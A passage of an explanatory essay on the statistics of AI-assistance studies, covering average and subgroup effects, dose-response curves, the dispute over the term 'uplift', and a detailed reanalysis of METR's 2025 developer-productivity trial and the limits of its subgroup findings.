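# Dose-Response and Subgroup Evidence in Studies of How Much AI Assistance Helps People

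## What a study of AI assistance estimates

Studies of AI assistance measure how access to an AI system changes what people can do, such as how fast a programmer finishes a piece of code or whether a novice completes a laboratory procedure. Researchers have run them on software developers, customer-service agents, law students and people attempting biology tasks relevant to weapons. Most report one main result, the average difference between people with AI and people without it. Two kinds of analysis show how this effect varies. A subgroup analysis compares the effect across kinds of people, such as novices and experts, or kinds of task. A dose-response analysis, which takes its name from pharmacology, relates the size of the effect to how much people use AI.

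### One person, one task

Suppose a programmer has a bug to fix this afternoon that would take her 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it. Statisticians call these times potential outcomes and write them Y(0) for the time without AI and Y(1) for the time with it. The individual effect compares the two, either as a saving of 20 minutes or as a −20% change in completion time (time with AI divided by time without it, minus one), where a negative figure means faster.

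She will fix the bug once, so an observer sees only one of the two times. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. Having her fix it twice would not help, because the second time she would know where the bug is. Alternating between AI and no AI over a series of similar tasks comes closer to observing both, but help on one task can change how she handles the next. She may start to rely on the tool, learn to ignore it, or fall out of practice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with this kind of carry-over.

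Researchers therefore settle for averages. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone in some population, which amounts to comparing a world where all of them have AI with a world where none do. The effect within a group is the same mean taken over people who share a characteristic, such as less than two years' experience. An average of zero is compatible with large effects in both directions:

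| Group | Mean time without AI | Mean time with AI | Change in completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 novices | 100 minutes | 80 minutes | −20% |
| 50 experts | 100 minutes | 120 minutes | +20% |
| All 100 people | 100 minutes | 100 minutes | 0% |

A manager who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the tool has no effect. With 75 novices and 25 experts, the bottom row would show −10%, even though the tool's effect on each group is unchanged.

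The zero also depends on how the effects are calculated. An individual effect can be a difference or a ratio, and *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* points out that this choice affects how individual effects combine into a population average. Suppose the experts need only 50 minutes without AI and 60 with it. The two percentages still average to zero, but the hundred people together save almost 7% of their time. An analyst who averages the logarithms of completion times, which reduces the influence of a few very slow tasks, would get about −2% from the original table. Two studies of the same tool can differ by this much even if the people and tasks are the same.

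Even a randomized trial cannot simply count the people whom AI made slower. Suppose half the people in a trial finish in 80 minutes and half in 120, both with AI and without it. The AI may have changed nothing for anyone, or it may have sped up every slow worker and slowed down every fast one. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note in *Causal Inference*, a review of the main formal frameworks, that even randomized data cannot reveal how the two potential outcomes (here, the times with and without AI) are related in the same person. A trial can recover part of this information by comparing groups that researchers defined beforehand, for example by speed on earlier tasks.

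### What random assignment secures

To estimate an average effect, a study needs a stand-in for the outcomes nobody saw. A randomized trial uses a coin toss, or its software equivalent, to decide who gets AI. Participants' characteristics can't influence the toss, so the two groups differ only by chance before the work begins, and each can stand in for the other. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) attributes the advantage to the researcher's control over assignment, which eliminates selection bias, the error that arises when the people who get a treatment already differ from those who do not.

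Observational studies lack that control. They compare people who chose to use AI with people who did not, and Gipiškis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that early adopters tend to be more skilled or more motivated, which makes the tool look better than it is. An analyst can adjust for recorded differences, such as experience, team or past output, but must then assume that among people alike on all of these, the choice to use AI was as good as random. This assumption is usually called "no unmeasured confounding". The analyst cannot confirm it from the records, because they don't include the factors that would violate it, such as motivation.

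Even with randomization, a study must assume that "access to AI" means the same thing for every participant and that one person's assignment does not affect another person's results. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such trials and found reasons to doubt both assumptions. One interviewee described a model that began refusing far more requests after an update the researchers did not control. Another expected much more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably cannot get the drug. A participant assigned to work without AI can open a chatbot in another window, which shrinks the measured effect if the AI helps.

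A sound trial also may not predict what happens elsewhere. Participants have to consent, and Athey and Imbens note that those who agree may differ from those who refuse. They trace most concerns about generalization to effects that differ between people. In the table above, for example, a trial with equal numbers of novices and experts gives the wrong average for a firm that employs three novices for every expert.

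Random assignment decides who is offered AI, but some people who are offered it never use it. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between everyone offered AI and everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. If 60 of 100 people use the tool and take 20% less time, while the other 40 ignore it and work as before, the intention-to-treat effect is −12%, assuming the two sets of people would otherwise take equally long. Dropping the 40 would change the estimate to −20%. But those 40 may be the busiest or most expert people in the sample, and researchers cannot identify and drop the similar people in the control group. McCoy (2017), in *Understanding the Intention-to-treat Principle in Randomized Controlled Trials*, therefore recommends keeping everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned, which preserves the comparability that randomization creates. *CONSORT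 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance that accompanies the main reporting standard for medical trials, also cautions that people excluded after allocation are unlikely to represent all participants. A separate calculation can estimate the complier effect, which is the effect on people who use AI because of the offer and would not have used it otherwise.

All of these estimates are uncertain, even when a trial enrols an entire workforce, because half of the potential outcomes are never observed. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of a long run of valid studies. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a single study's interval shows the effect sizes most compatible with the data if the assumptions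 behind the calculation hold, and that 95% is not the probability that the true effect lies inside that interval.

### Moderators and later behaviour

A moderator is a characteristic, fixed before assignment, that the size of the effect varies with. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews*, a consensus statement from health research, distinguishes moderators from characteristics that only predict the outcome. If experts finish sooner than novices with or without AI, experience is a predictor. It is a moderator only if AI changes experts' and novices' times by different amounts. In the table, the two groups' effects differ by 40 percentage points, a difference statisticians call an interaction.

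Researchers often sort people by hours of use, number of prompts or share of suggestions accepted. These measures resemble characteristics of a person, but they depend on how people respond after assignment to the tool, the task and their circumstances. A heavy user may be enthusiastic or may be stuck on a hard problem. Researchers also can't identify a matching set of people in the group without AI, because nobody knows which of them would have become heavy users.

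*When Less Is More* (2026) describes a firm that required employees to send an AI tool 200 queries. Among employees who used the tool at all, 12% sent exactly 200 and 95% sent no more than 220. When the firm lowered the target to 100, the spike at 200 moved to 100. The query counts therefore largely reflected the firm's rule rather than how much employees relied on AI.

### Dose-response curves

A dose-response curve shows, for each amount of AI assistance, what the average outcome would be if everyone in the population received that amount. The dose can be hours, prompts, tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes), length of access, or the model's capability. Each person has a potential outcome for every dose, but researchers can observe only one of them.

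Performance plotted against the amount of AI use might rise all the way, with each further hour adding something. It might rise and then go flat past a threshold, as when a programmer has understood an error message and gains nothing from more prompts about it. Or it might rise, peak and fall, because people start to use AI where they would do better without it.

The formal model in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) shows how accuracy can fall as people rely more on AI. In the model, a worker defers to the AI on any question where her own chance of being right is below some cutoff. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time. As her cutoff rises towards 70%, she hands over questions that the AI answers better than she does, and accuracy improves. Past 70%, she also hands over questions she would have answered better herself, and accuracy falls. Accuracy therefore peaks when the cutoff equals the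 AI's accuracy. Because this result is derived from assumptions, it establishes only that overuse can reduce accuracy. That can happen even when a worker who always defers is more accurate than one who never does.

Dose also builds up over time. Wang and Baiocchi split the effect of long exposure into the sum of an immediate effect, on a person's first use of the tool, and a habituation effect, which is whatever repeated use then adds or takes away. If a tool cuts completion time by 20% on first use, but people then grow careless with it and lose 15 percentage points of that gain, the total effect is a 5% cut. A one-day trial would measure a 20% cut. Their "skilling effect" compares people who lose the tool after repeated use with people who never had it. The mathematics assumes an unchanging algorithm that recommends a single decision. Most chat assistants don't fit that description, but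 Wang and Baiocchi argue that the same concerns still apply.

A plot of output against the hours people chose to spend with AI has the same axes as a dose-response curve, but its shape can be quite different because heavy users differ from light users in other ways.

### The dispute over "uplift"

Researchers on AI and human performance use "uplift" for what they measure, mainly in two senses. The broad sense covers any gain in performance. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting safety evaluations, quote a definition in which human uplift studies measure how access to a model affects performance on a task relative to existing tools such as internet search. In the narrow sense, uplift means added capability for harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a framework for "harmful capability uplift". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for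 CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, reports a study of 527 teams of non-specialists that compared access to an unreleased model with access to the internet. Gipiškis and colleagues note a third usage, from OpenAI, for changes in a model's own performance between versions.

Even researchers who use the term "uplift" find fault with it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion "not well defined and therefore difficult to operationalize". Paskov and colleagues keep "human uplift study" because it has become the consensus label, but they call it a misnomer because some of these studies find that AI does not improve performance.

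Gipiškis and colleagues would drop the term "uplift". They argue that it presupposes improvement, and that treating improvement as the expected result biases how researchers design, analyse and report their studies. They would instead describe a trial as "estimating the effect of [AI system] on [human outcome] for [population] compared with [counterfactual]". For example, a trial might estimate the effect of a named coding assistant on completion time for developers with at least five years' experience, compared with the same editor without the assistant.

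The last blank, the alternative to AI access, matters most because authors often leave it empty. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, so people working with "no AI" already had some help. The formula omits how long people had the tool and how well they had learned to use it, so the same sentence could describe an hour of untrained access or a month of coached access. A longer template in the same paper adds the study period. Policy documents will probably keep using the short label "uplift" rather than the four-part sentence. The label does little harm if it means the change in a person's performance caused by access to AI, compared with a stated alternative, and if that change can be zero or negative.

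### Which effect a decision needs

An employer deciding whether to buy licences for a whole department cares about the department's total output. That total combines everyone's gains and losses and includes people who ignore the tool, so the intention-to-treat average is close to the right number if the trial's mix of staff resembles the employer's. Effects within groups become useful if the employer can choose who gets a licence. In the table, buying licences for everyone produces no net gain, but buying them only for the novices does.

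For someone assessing the risk that AI helps people build a weapon, a hundred people whom AI confuses do not offset one whom it enables. Suppose that nobody in a control group of 100 completes a dangerous task, and that two of 100 people with AI do. The average effect is two percentage points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. An employer could reasonably ignore that effect, but a risk assessor has to find out who the two people were and whether others could have succeeded with more time or practice.

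Comparing the best tenth of each group may not show how AI affects the most capable users, because the people who perform best with AI may not be the ones who perform best without it. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a difference between two such quantiles need not be the effect on any particular person.

The most worrying users may also be future ones. One interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study complained that researchers conflate how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use it after a few more years of improvement. Another expected little uplift for a complete novice, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning the tools. Real attackers also do not sign up for trials, so researchers recruit students and professionals, who have different motives and may be less persistent. A risk threshold based on their average result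 could therefore be well below what a determined person would manage.

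## How an average effect is split by group, and how the split misleads

Each subgroup contains only part of a trial's data, so the estimate of its effect is noisier than the estimate for the whole trial, and the difference between two subgroups' estimates is noisier still. A 2025 trial by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, is a good example because METR published a long list of subgroup comparisons along with the data.

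### METR's trial of 246 programming tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs, feature requests and other tasks, most meant to take two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow any AI tools or none. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that edits files, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

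Tasks took 19% longer when METR allowed AI, with a 95% confidence interval that METR (2026) gives as +2% to +39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their completion time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. METR also asked economists and machine-learning researchers to predict the result, and they expected cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

Developers did not have to use AI on the AI-allowed tasks, so the 19% is an intention-to-treat effect. METR's reviewers labelled 44 screen recordings of these tasks and found that developers had prompted no AI model in about 16% of them. The reviewers also found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed. The models are long out of date, and METR's follow-up from late 2025 found weak evidence of a speedup, but the arithmetic of the splits does not depend on the model.

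### The regression and its interaction term

Becker and colleagues estimate the effect with a linear regression on the logarithm of completion time:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and AI equals 1 if METR allowed AI on the task and 0 if not. F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI, used as a proxy for its difficulty, and δ is the rate at which actual time rises with forecast time. α is the baseline constant, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The coefficient of interest is β, the average difference in log time between AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks with the same forecast. Since a difference of logs is the log of a ratio, e^β − 1 is the proportional change in completion time. METR's estimate of β is about 0.174, and e^0.174 is about 1.19, so tasks took an estimated 19% longer when AI was allowed.

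Including the forecast term changes the estimate considerably. By chance, slightly harder tasks landed in the AI-allowed group (an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, versus 106 for the rest), and a plain comparison of average times would have given +34%. Developers made their forecasts before METR randomized the tasks, so AI could not have influenced the forecasts, and adjusting for them does not undo the randomization.

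To ask whether the effect differs between two groups, Becker and colleagues add two terms:

log T = α + β₁·AI + β₂·X + β₃·(AI × X) + δ·log F + ε

X equals 1 for one group, say familiar tasks, and 0 for the other. β₂ is the gap in log time between the groups without AI. The product AI × X equals 1 only for familiar tasks with AI allowed, so β₃, the interaction, is the extra effect of AI on those tasks. The change in completion time is e^β₁ − 1 for unfamiliar tasks and e^(β₁ + β₃) − 1 for familiar ones. If β₁ were 0.05 and β₃ were 0.25, AI would lengthen unfamiliar tasks by 5% and familiar ones by 35%. Because the effects are on log time, e^β₃ is the ratio of AI's multiplier on familiar tasks to its multiplier on unfamiliar ones, which here is 1.35 divided by 1.05, or about 1.28.

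Randomization makes each of the two effects trustworthy apart from chance error, but it does not explain why they differ. METR randomized whether developers could use AI on a task, but could not randomize how familiar they were with it. If developers' most familiar tasks are also in the oldest and messiest parts of the code, β₃ reflects both familiarity and the state of the code. Differences between groups of people are even harder to explain. Seven of the 16 developers had used Cursor before, but they also differ from the other nine in their projects, programming languages and habits.

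### Why a difference needs so much more data

Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, works out the price of a subgroup comparison. Take a trial of N tasks, half with AI and half without, whose results vary with standard deviation σ. An average over n tasks has variance σ²/n, and when an analyst subtracts one average from another, their variances add. The standard error of the overall effect, which is the typical size of its chance error, is therefore

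√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Now split the tasks into two equal groups. Estimating the interaction takes four averages over N/4 tasks each, with and without AI in both groups:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

When a sample is split into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the overall effect. Each group has half the data, which makes the standard error of its effect √2 times larger, and subtracting one group's effect from the other's multiplies the standard error by √2 again.

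Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. If the interaction is as large as the overall effect, estimating it with the same relative precision takes 4 times the data. If the interaction is half as large, its standard error must be cut to a quarter, which takes 16 times the data.

The factor of 16 depends on a guess about how much effects vary. Gelman thinks half the overall effect is a reasonable default for the interaction when a treatment does roughly the same thing for everybody, such as a gain of 15 points in one group and 25 in the other. With gains of 10 and 30, the factor falls to 4, and with gains of 0 and 40, estimating the interaction takes no more data than estimating the average effect. AI assistance may well produce interactions this large, since a tool can plausibly help with one task and get in the way on another. The standard error of the interaction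 does not depend on how large the effects are. It is at best twice that of the overall effect, when the groups are equal in size, and rises to 3.3 times if one group holds only a tenth of the tasks.

METR's 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39, or from 0.020 to 0.329 in logarithms. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error of β is about 0.079. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, an independent reanalysis, gives 0.080. For the difference between two equal halves of the tasks, the standard error doubles to 0.158. A trial has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the true difference is 2.8 standard errors, which here is 0.44. If the two halves are equally far from the average of 0.174, their effects are 0.395 and −0.047. The trial could therefore reliably detect a difference between the halves only if AI slowed one by about 48% and sped up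 the other by about 5%.

Smaller differences between groups would usually go undetected. If AI slowed half the sample by 30% and the other half by 9%, the interaction would be as large as the overall effect, and METR would have had about a 20% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require roughly 1,600 tasks. At two hours a task and the $150 an hour that METR paid, developer pay alone would cost about $480,000. For an interaction half as large, an 80% chance would require more than 6,000 tasks.

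When a sample is split into two equal halves, their effects differ significantly only if the gap between them is wider than the 95% confidence interval for the overall effect. METR's overall interval runs from +2% to +39%, so if the estimates for both halves fall within that range, the difference between them is no larger than chance could produce.

Even these figures overstate the precision of comparisons between developers. METR's standard interval treats the 246 tasks as independent. When Becker and colleagues instead resampled developers first and then tasks within developers, the interval became somewhat wider. Evidence about what kind of person gains from AI comes from only 16 people, however many tasks each of them completes.

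### What METR found in its subgroups

Becker and colleagues compared the effect across several characteristics of tasks and developers.

| Characteristic | When developers reported it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the type of task | Before assignment, in the second half of the study only | More slowdown on familiar tasks |
| Need for documentation and other outside resources | Before assignment, in the second half of the study only | More slowdown on tasks that METR classed as low-need |
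| Time saving forecast for the task | Before assignment | No slowdown where the forecast saving was a third or more; more slowdown as the forecast shrank |
| Earlier use of Copilot, Cursor or web chatbots | In surveys about their history | No meaningful difference |
| Style of AI use during the study | Afterwards | No clear difference |
| Whether AI led them to do more than the task required | Afterwards | Less slowdown among those who said yes |

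Developers rated their familiarity with each type of task from 1 to 5, and METR counted ratings above 3 as familiar. Becker and colleagues call the resulting evidence "moderate", and the developers' remarks are consistent with it. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes to a project) thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said that no agent could beat the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code.

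It is unclear whether the result for outside resources supports the familiarity explanation, because the direction of the rating scale is in doubt. As reported, the result seems to give independent support, since people need fewer references for work they know. But in the questionnaire that Becker and colleagues print, a rating of 3 means that the developer could finish the task entirely from memory, while they describe ratings above 2 as high need. Reinhart (2025), in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a teaching exercise based on METR's data, also labels the scale so that 3 means many resources. If developers answered the questionnaire as printed and METR split the ratings as described, the result is backwards, and AI slowed people down more on tasks that required looking things up, which would count against the familiarity explanation.

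The split by forecast is the most interesting. Developers misjudged the average effect by more than 40 percentage points, but they seem to have known which tasks suited the tool better. They recorded their forecasts before assignment, and the slowdown shrank steadily across three groups of tasks. Chance is less likely to produce a steady trend across three groups than a gap between two. The split still uses the same 246 tasks as every other row in the table.

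The results for style of use are noisy enough to be interpreted in different ways. Becker and colleagues asked developers whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it or used it as much as possible. In a figure caption they report greater slowdown among the experimenters and maximal users, but in the text they see no clear effect. The estimated slowdown varied even more in their checks on unfinished work. It rose from 19% to 42% when they left out developers who had failed to finish some AI-disallowed tasks, but was 21% when they left out everyone with any unfinished task of either kind.

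Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might explain the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed, found evidence against six, and classed ten as unclear. They warn against relying on any single piece of this evidence because the study was "not powered for statistically significant multiple comparisons", and they describe the whole analysis as speculative. Of the five factors they favour, only familiarity is supported by a comparison between groups of tasks. The evidence for the other four (overoptimism, large codebases, unreliable AI output and unwritten knowledge about the project) comes from forecasts, interviews, usage records and contrasts with earlier trials.

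### Fifty hours of Cursor

Becker and colleagues also grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had already used Cursor, counting both use before the study and time on AI-allowed tasks during it. They saw no clear gain over the first 50 hours. Above 50 hours, AI-allowed tasks took about 25% less time. Taken at face value, this would mean that the slowdown affects beginners and that a few weeks of practice could remove it. They considered it plausible that developers benefit more from Cursor after long experience with it.

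The group above 50 hours had one developer. Even with 28 tasks, the most any developer in the trial completed, the standard error of one person's effect would be about 0.23, and an estimate of −25% would have a 95% interval from about −53% to +19%.

After the paper appeared online, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their history and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study began. AI had slowed this developer down, and moving their tasks into the top group changed that group's estimate from about −25% to about zero. Becker and colleagues reported the correction in a footnote but left their figure unchanged to treat all the developers' reports consistently.

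The corrected zero is hardly better evidence than the original −25%. It is the average for two people, one who worked faster with AI and one who worked slower, and adding a third person could change it again. Even a well-supported gain among people with more than 50 hours of AI use would be ambiguous. Becker and colleagues point out that people who rely on AI for a long time may get worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful even if they were no better at using it. Hours of use also build up during the study, so the groups differ in when people did the work as well as in who did it.

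Becker and colleagues also ran a check that avoids the problem of tiny groups. They dropped up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks that each developer completed and found about the same slowdown. This is some evidence against a learning effect within the first dozen or so hours, but it doesn't rule out one that takes longer to appear.

### How chance produces a subgroup

When no difference exists, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in 20. If an analyst runs 20 independent tests under those conditions, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). That is not METR's error rate, because its comparisons reuse the same tasks and so are not independent, and because it ran no test of this kind for many of the 21 factors. Still, anyone who looks at enough splits of a trial with no real differences will probably find one that seems to matter.

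The classic example of a misleading split comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin for people with suspected heart attacks. In the month after treatment, 804 of 8,587 patients assigned to aspirin died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of 8,600 in the comparison group. According to *Astrology aspirin and your heart*, a journal's editors or reviewers then asked for results by subgroup. The trial's statistician, Richard Peto, objected to such dredging on principle. He agreed to supply the results but first published an analysis by star sign. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) reports that 150 patients born under Libra or Gemini died with aspirin and 147 without it, compared with 654 and 869 among all other patients. Aspirin seemed to halve mortality among Capricorns.

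Testing the difference between groups directly, as is usually advised, would not have shown that the star-sign result was due to chance. If each group had about as many patients on aspirin as off it, aspirin's effect in Libra and Gemini differs from its effect in the other ten signs by about 2.4 standard errors, which passes a 5% test. But the test assumes that the two signs were picked before anyone saw the results, and Peto and his colleagues picked them by looking at all twelve and combining the worst. When twelve groups differ only by chance, the two worst will on average differ from the other ten by about 2.1 standard errors, so a difference of 2.4 is close to what chance alone would give.

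Doctors have acted on subgroup results that were no more reliable. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 stroke-prevention trial of 585 patients, 179 of them women. A subgroup analysis suggested that aspirin did not help the women, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin after minor strokes for men only. The agency did not extend the approval to women until 1998.

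A result like that one for women can lead readers to conclude wrongly that an effect differs between groups because it is significant in one and not in the other. For example, suppose METR's slowdown had been 27% on familiar tasks and 12% on unfamiliar ones, with equal numbers of each. Each half would have a standard error of about 0.11, so the effect would be significant on familiar tasks, at 2.1 standard errors, but not on unfamiliar ones, at 1.0. This would not show that AI slows people down only on familiar tasks, because the gap between the halves would be only 0.8 times its own standard error. A gap at least that large would occur by chance in more than 40% of trials in which familiarity made no difference.

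The choice of cut-off adds more chances to find a difference between groups. A scale from 1 to 5 can be divided in four places, and hours of experience can be divided in dozens. METR set its cut-off for familiarity so that the two groups would be about equal in size, which makes no use of completion times. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's follow-up data to try several thresholds for the time that developers expected AI to save. TFD chose 60 minutes because it gave larger differences, with a 12% speedup above the threshold and 5% below it. TFD disclosed this search and wanted a figure at the high end of the plausible range, and for that purpose the choice is defensible. If TFD had reported only the final threshold, readers could not have known that the gap was partly a product of the search.

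Using small groups also exaggerates the effects that are detected. Gelman considers a trial with an 80% chance of detecting its main effect and an interaction half as large as that effect. The chance of detecting the interaction is only 10%, and the estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times the true value. This happens even in an honest analysis, because only an overestimate is large enough to reach significance in a noisy comparison. In METR's trial, suppose AI truly slowed one half of the tasks by 24% and the other by 14%. The narrowest split that could reach significance is a slowdown of 39% in the first half and 2% in the second, so any significant finding in the right direction would overstate the difference by a factor of at least 3.5 on the log scale. It would also suggest that AI makes almost no difference to the second half, when the true slowdown is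 14%.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest protection is to choose the comparison in advance. Peto recommends that a trial's protocol specify one subgroup analysis, where there are good reasons to expect a large difference, and predict its direction. His example is clot-dissolving treatment for heart attacks, which researchers expected to work better the sooner patients received it. He adds that protocols with several pre-specified subgroups can still produce answers that are wrong in important ways. An analyst can compensate for running several tests by demanding stronger evidence from each, but this reduces statistical power. With a correction for 20 tests, the smallest split METR could reliably have detected was one in which AI slowed one half by about 61% and sped up the other by about 12%. Even a single comparison chosen in advance would have needed the 48% slowdown and 5% speedup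 worked out earlier, because pre-specification reduces false positives but adds no data.

Peto also advises giving little weight to subgroup results and assuming that the overall proportional effect applies roughly to everyone. For aspirin and star signs this is plainly right. But the advice suits drugs better than AI tools. A drug that prevents clots seldom causes them in a different kind of patient, whereas an assistant that works well in a popular programming language may mislead someone working in an obscure one. For a trial like METR's, the overall figure is a sensible starting estimate for any group, but it should be treated as more uncertain for that group than the overall confidence interval implies.

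Readers can assess a subgroup claim from a completed study with the checklist in *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020). It covers medical trials and meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies. "Effect modification" is the medical term for an interaction. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics*, the plan for a survey of cancer-drug trials, uses the checklist's version for randomized trials, which has five core questions. The questions are whether the researchers correctly predicted the direction of the difference, whether earlier evidence supports it, whether a test for interaction makes chance an unlikely explanation, whether the researchers tested only a few moderators or allowed for the number they tested, and whether they avoided arbitrary cut-offs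 on continuous measures.

METR's familiarity result would get mixed ratings on ICEMAN. Its direction is supported by earlier studies, which found smaller gains among more experienced people, but METR examined many other factors and split a five-point scale in two. The Cursor result would do badly on nearly every question. But a low rating does not show that the groups are alike. *Effectiveness of dual active ingredient insecticide-treated nets in preventing malaria*, a review that applied ICEMAN to its own subgroups, notes that the instrument is not meant to rule out a true difference. In a trial as small as METR's, real and spurious differences would often get the same low rating.

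Partial pooling deals with small groups by moving each group's estimate towards the overall average, and it moves the noisiest estimates furthest. In its simplest form the adjusted estimate is

w × (group estimate) + (1 − w) × (overall average), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's own estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups. The larger τ is relative to s, the closer the adjusted estimate stays to the group's own result rather than the average. Take the developer whose tasks took 25% less time with AI, and suppose again that the estimate rests on 28 tasks, so that s is about 0.23. If τ is 0.15, meaning that about two-thirds of developers have true effects on task time between +2% and +38%, then w is about 0.3 and the adjusted estimate is a slowdown of about 4%, which is smaller than the average slowdown.

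The difficulty is choosing τ, because the same developer's estimate would be +17% with τ at 0.05 and about −19% with τ at 0.5. An analyst can estimate τ from the data, but 16 developers are too few to estimate it precisely. Reinhart suggests such a model, with an AI effect that varies by developer, as an exercise for students. TFD fitted one to the follow-up data and found an average speedup of 7% and a largest individual speedup of 25%. If the model pulled that largest estimate too little toward the average, the developer would probably look somewhat less exceptional in a second trial because of regression to the mean.

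*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* applies the same idea to whole trials. It treats METR's study as one draw from a collection of possible studies with different developers, projects and methods, and uses values from medicine and economics for how much results vary between studies. Under one set of these values, the average effect across such studies has a 95% chance of lying between −55% and +193%. The range is wide mostly because of the borrowed values, since a single trial contains no information on how much trials differ.

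Pooling also has a drawback for anyone worried about misuse. It improves estimates on average by treating unusual results as partly luck, so it shrinks the estimate for a truly exceptional person as well as for someone whose result was a fluke. Researchers would have to test the same person again to tell the two apart.

Causal forests use an algorithm to search for groups with different effects. A single causal tree tries many characteristics and cut-offs, divides the sample where the effects on either side differ most, and then repeats the search within each part. A forest averages over many trees, each grown on a random portion of the data. "Honest" trees use one part of the sample to decide where to split and a separate part to estimate the effect in each group, so noise that made a cut-off look good in the first part doesn't bias the estimates from the second. A researcher can take the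 same precaution without an algorithm by looking for a promising subgroup in half the data and testing it once in the other half.

Using separate samples to find and test a split reduces precision. If METR set aside half of its 246 tasks to find a split, the other 123 could confirm a difference between two equal groups only if it were very large, with AI slowing one group by about 63% and speeding up the other by about 13%. Correcting for 20 tests would reduce precision by about as much. A forest recovers some of the lost precision because a task used to find splits in one tree can be used to estimate effects in another, but it still needs far more data than trials of AI assistance usually collect.

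Even large samples may not be enough to predict reliably how treatment effects differ between patients. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, tested 17 such methods on two trials of aspirin after a stroke, with 19,435 and 21,106 patients. They trained each method on two-thirds of a trial's patients and checked its predictions on the remaining third. One measure was the chance that, of two matched pairs of patients, the pair with the larger observed effect also had the larger predicted effect. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the first trial, causal forests scored 0.59 on the patients used for training and 0.51 on new ones. A method based on ordinary random forests fell from 0.97 to 0.49. None of the 17 methods performed reliably on new patients, whether those patients came from the same trial or the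 other one.

Aspirin may help most stroke patients to a similar degree, which would have left little variation for the methods to detect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they cite some evidence that the effect differs between men and women. In their simulations, where they knew the true effects, simple regressions with the right variables recovered the differences, while causal forests did poorly. In the real trials, the methods still divided patients into those predicted to benefit from aspirin and those predicted to be harmed by it. A researcher who had not held back a third of the patients would have had no sign that these predictions were wrong.

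## Experience: whether novices or experts gain more

The evidence conflicts on whether AI helps weak or strong workers more. In a trial of business writing and in the records of a customer-support operation, the weakest workers improved most. In a trial with small-business owners, the weakest did worse with AI and the strongest seemed to do better.

These studies also use "experience" to mean different things. A lawyer who has worked for twenty years is skilled in her occupation, but she may know little about the company whose merger she is handling, and she may never have used a chatbot. Occupational skill determines how good people's work would be without AI. Familiarity with the particular task, client or codebase determines how much relevant information they have that the AI lacks. Practice with AI tools affects how much they can get out of them. METR's developers were all highly skilled,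 and its splits compared them by task familiarity and by hours of Cursor use.

### Narrower gaps in writing and customer support

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals in early 2023 and gave each two writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the two tasks, they offered a random half ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Professionals from the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had access to AI. On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average, and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes (about 40%) less. The ChatGPT group's grades were also 0.45 standard deviations higher.

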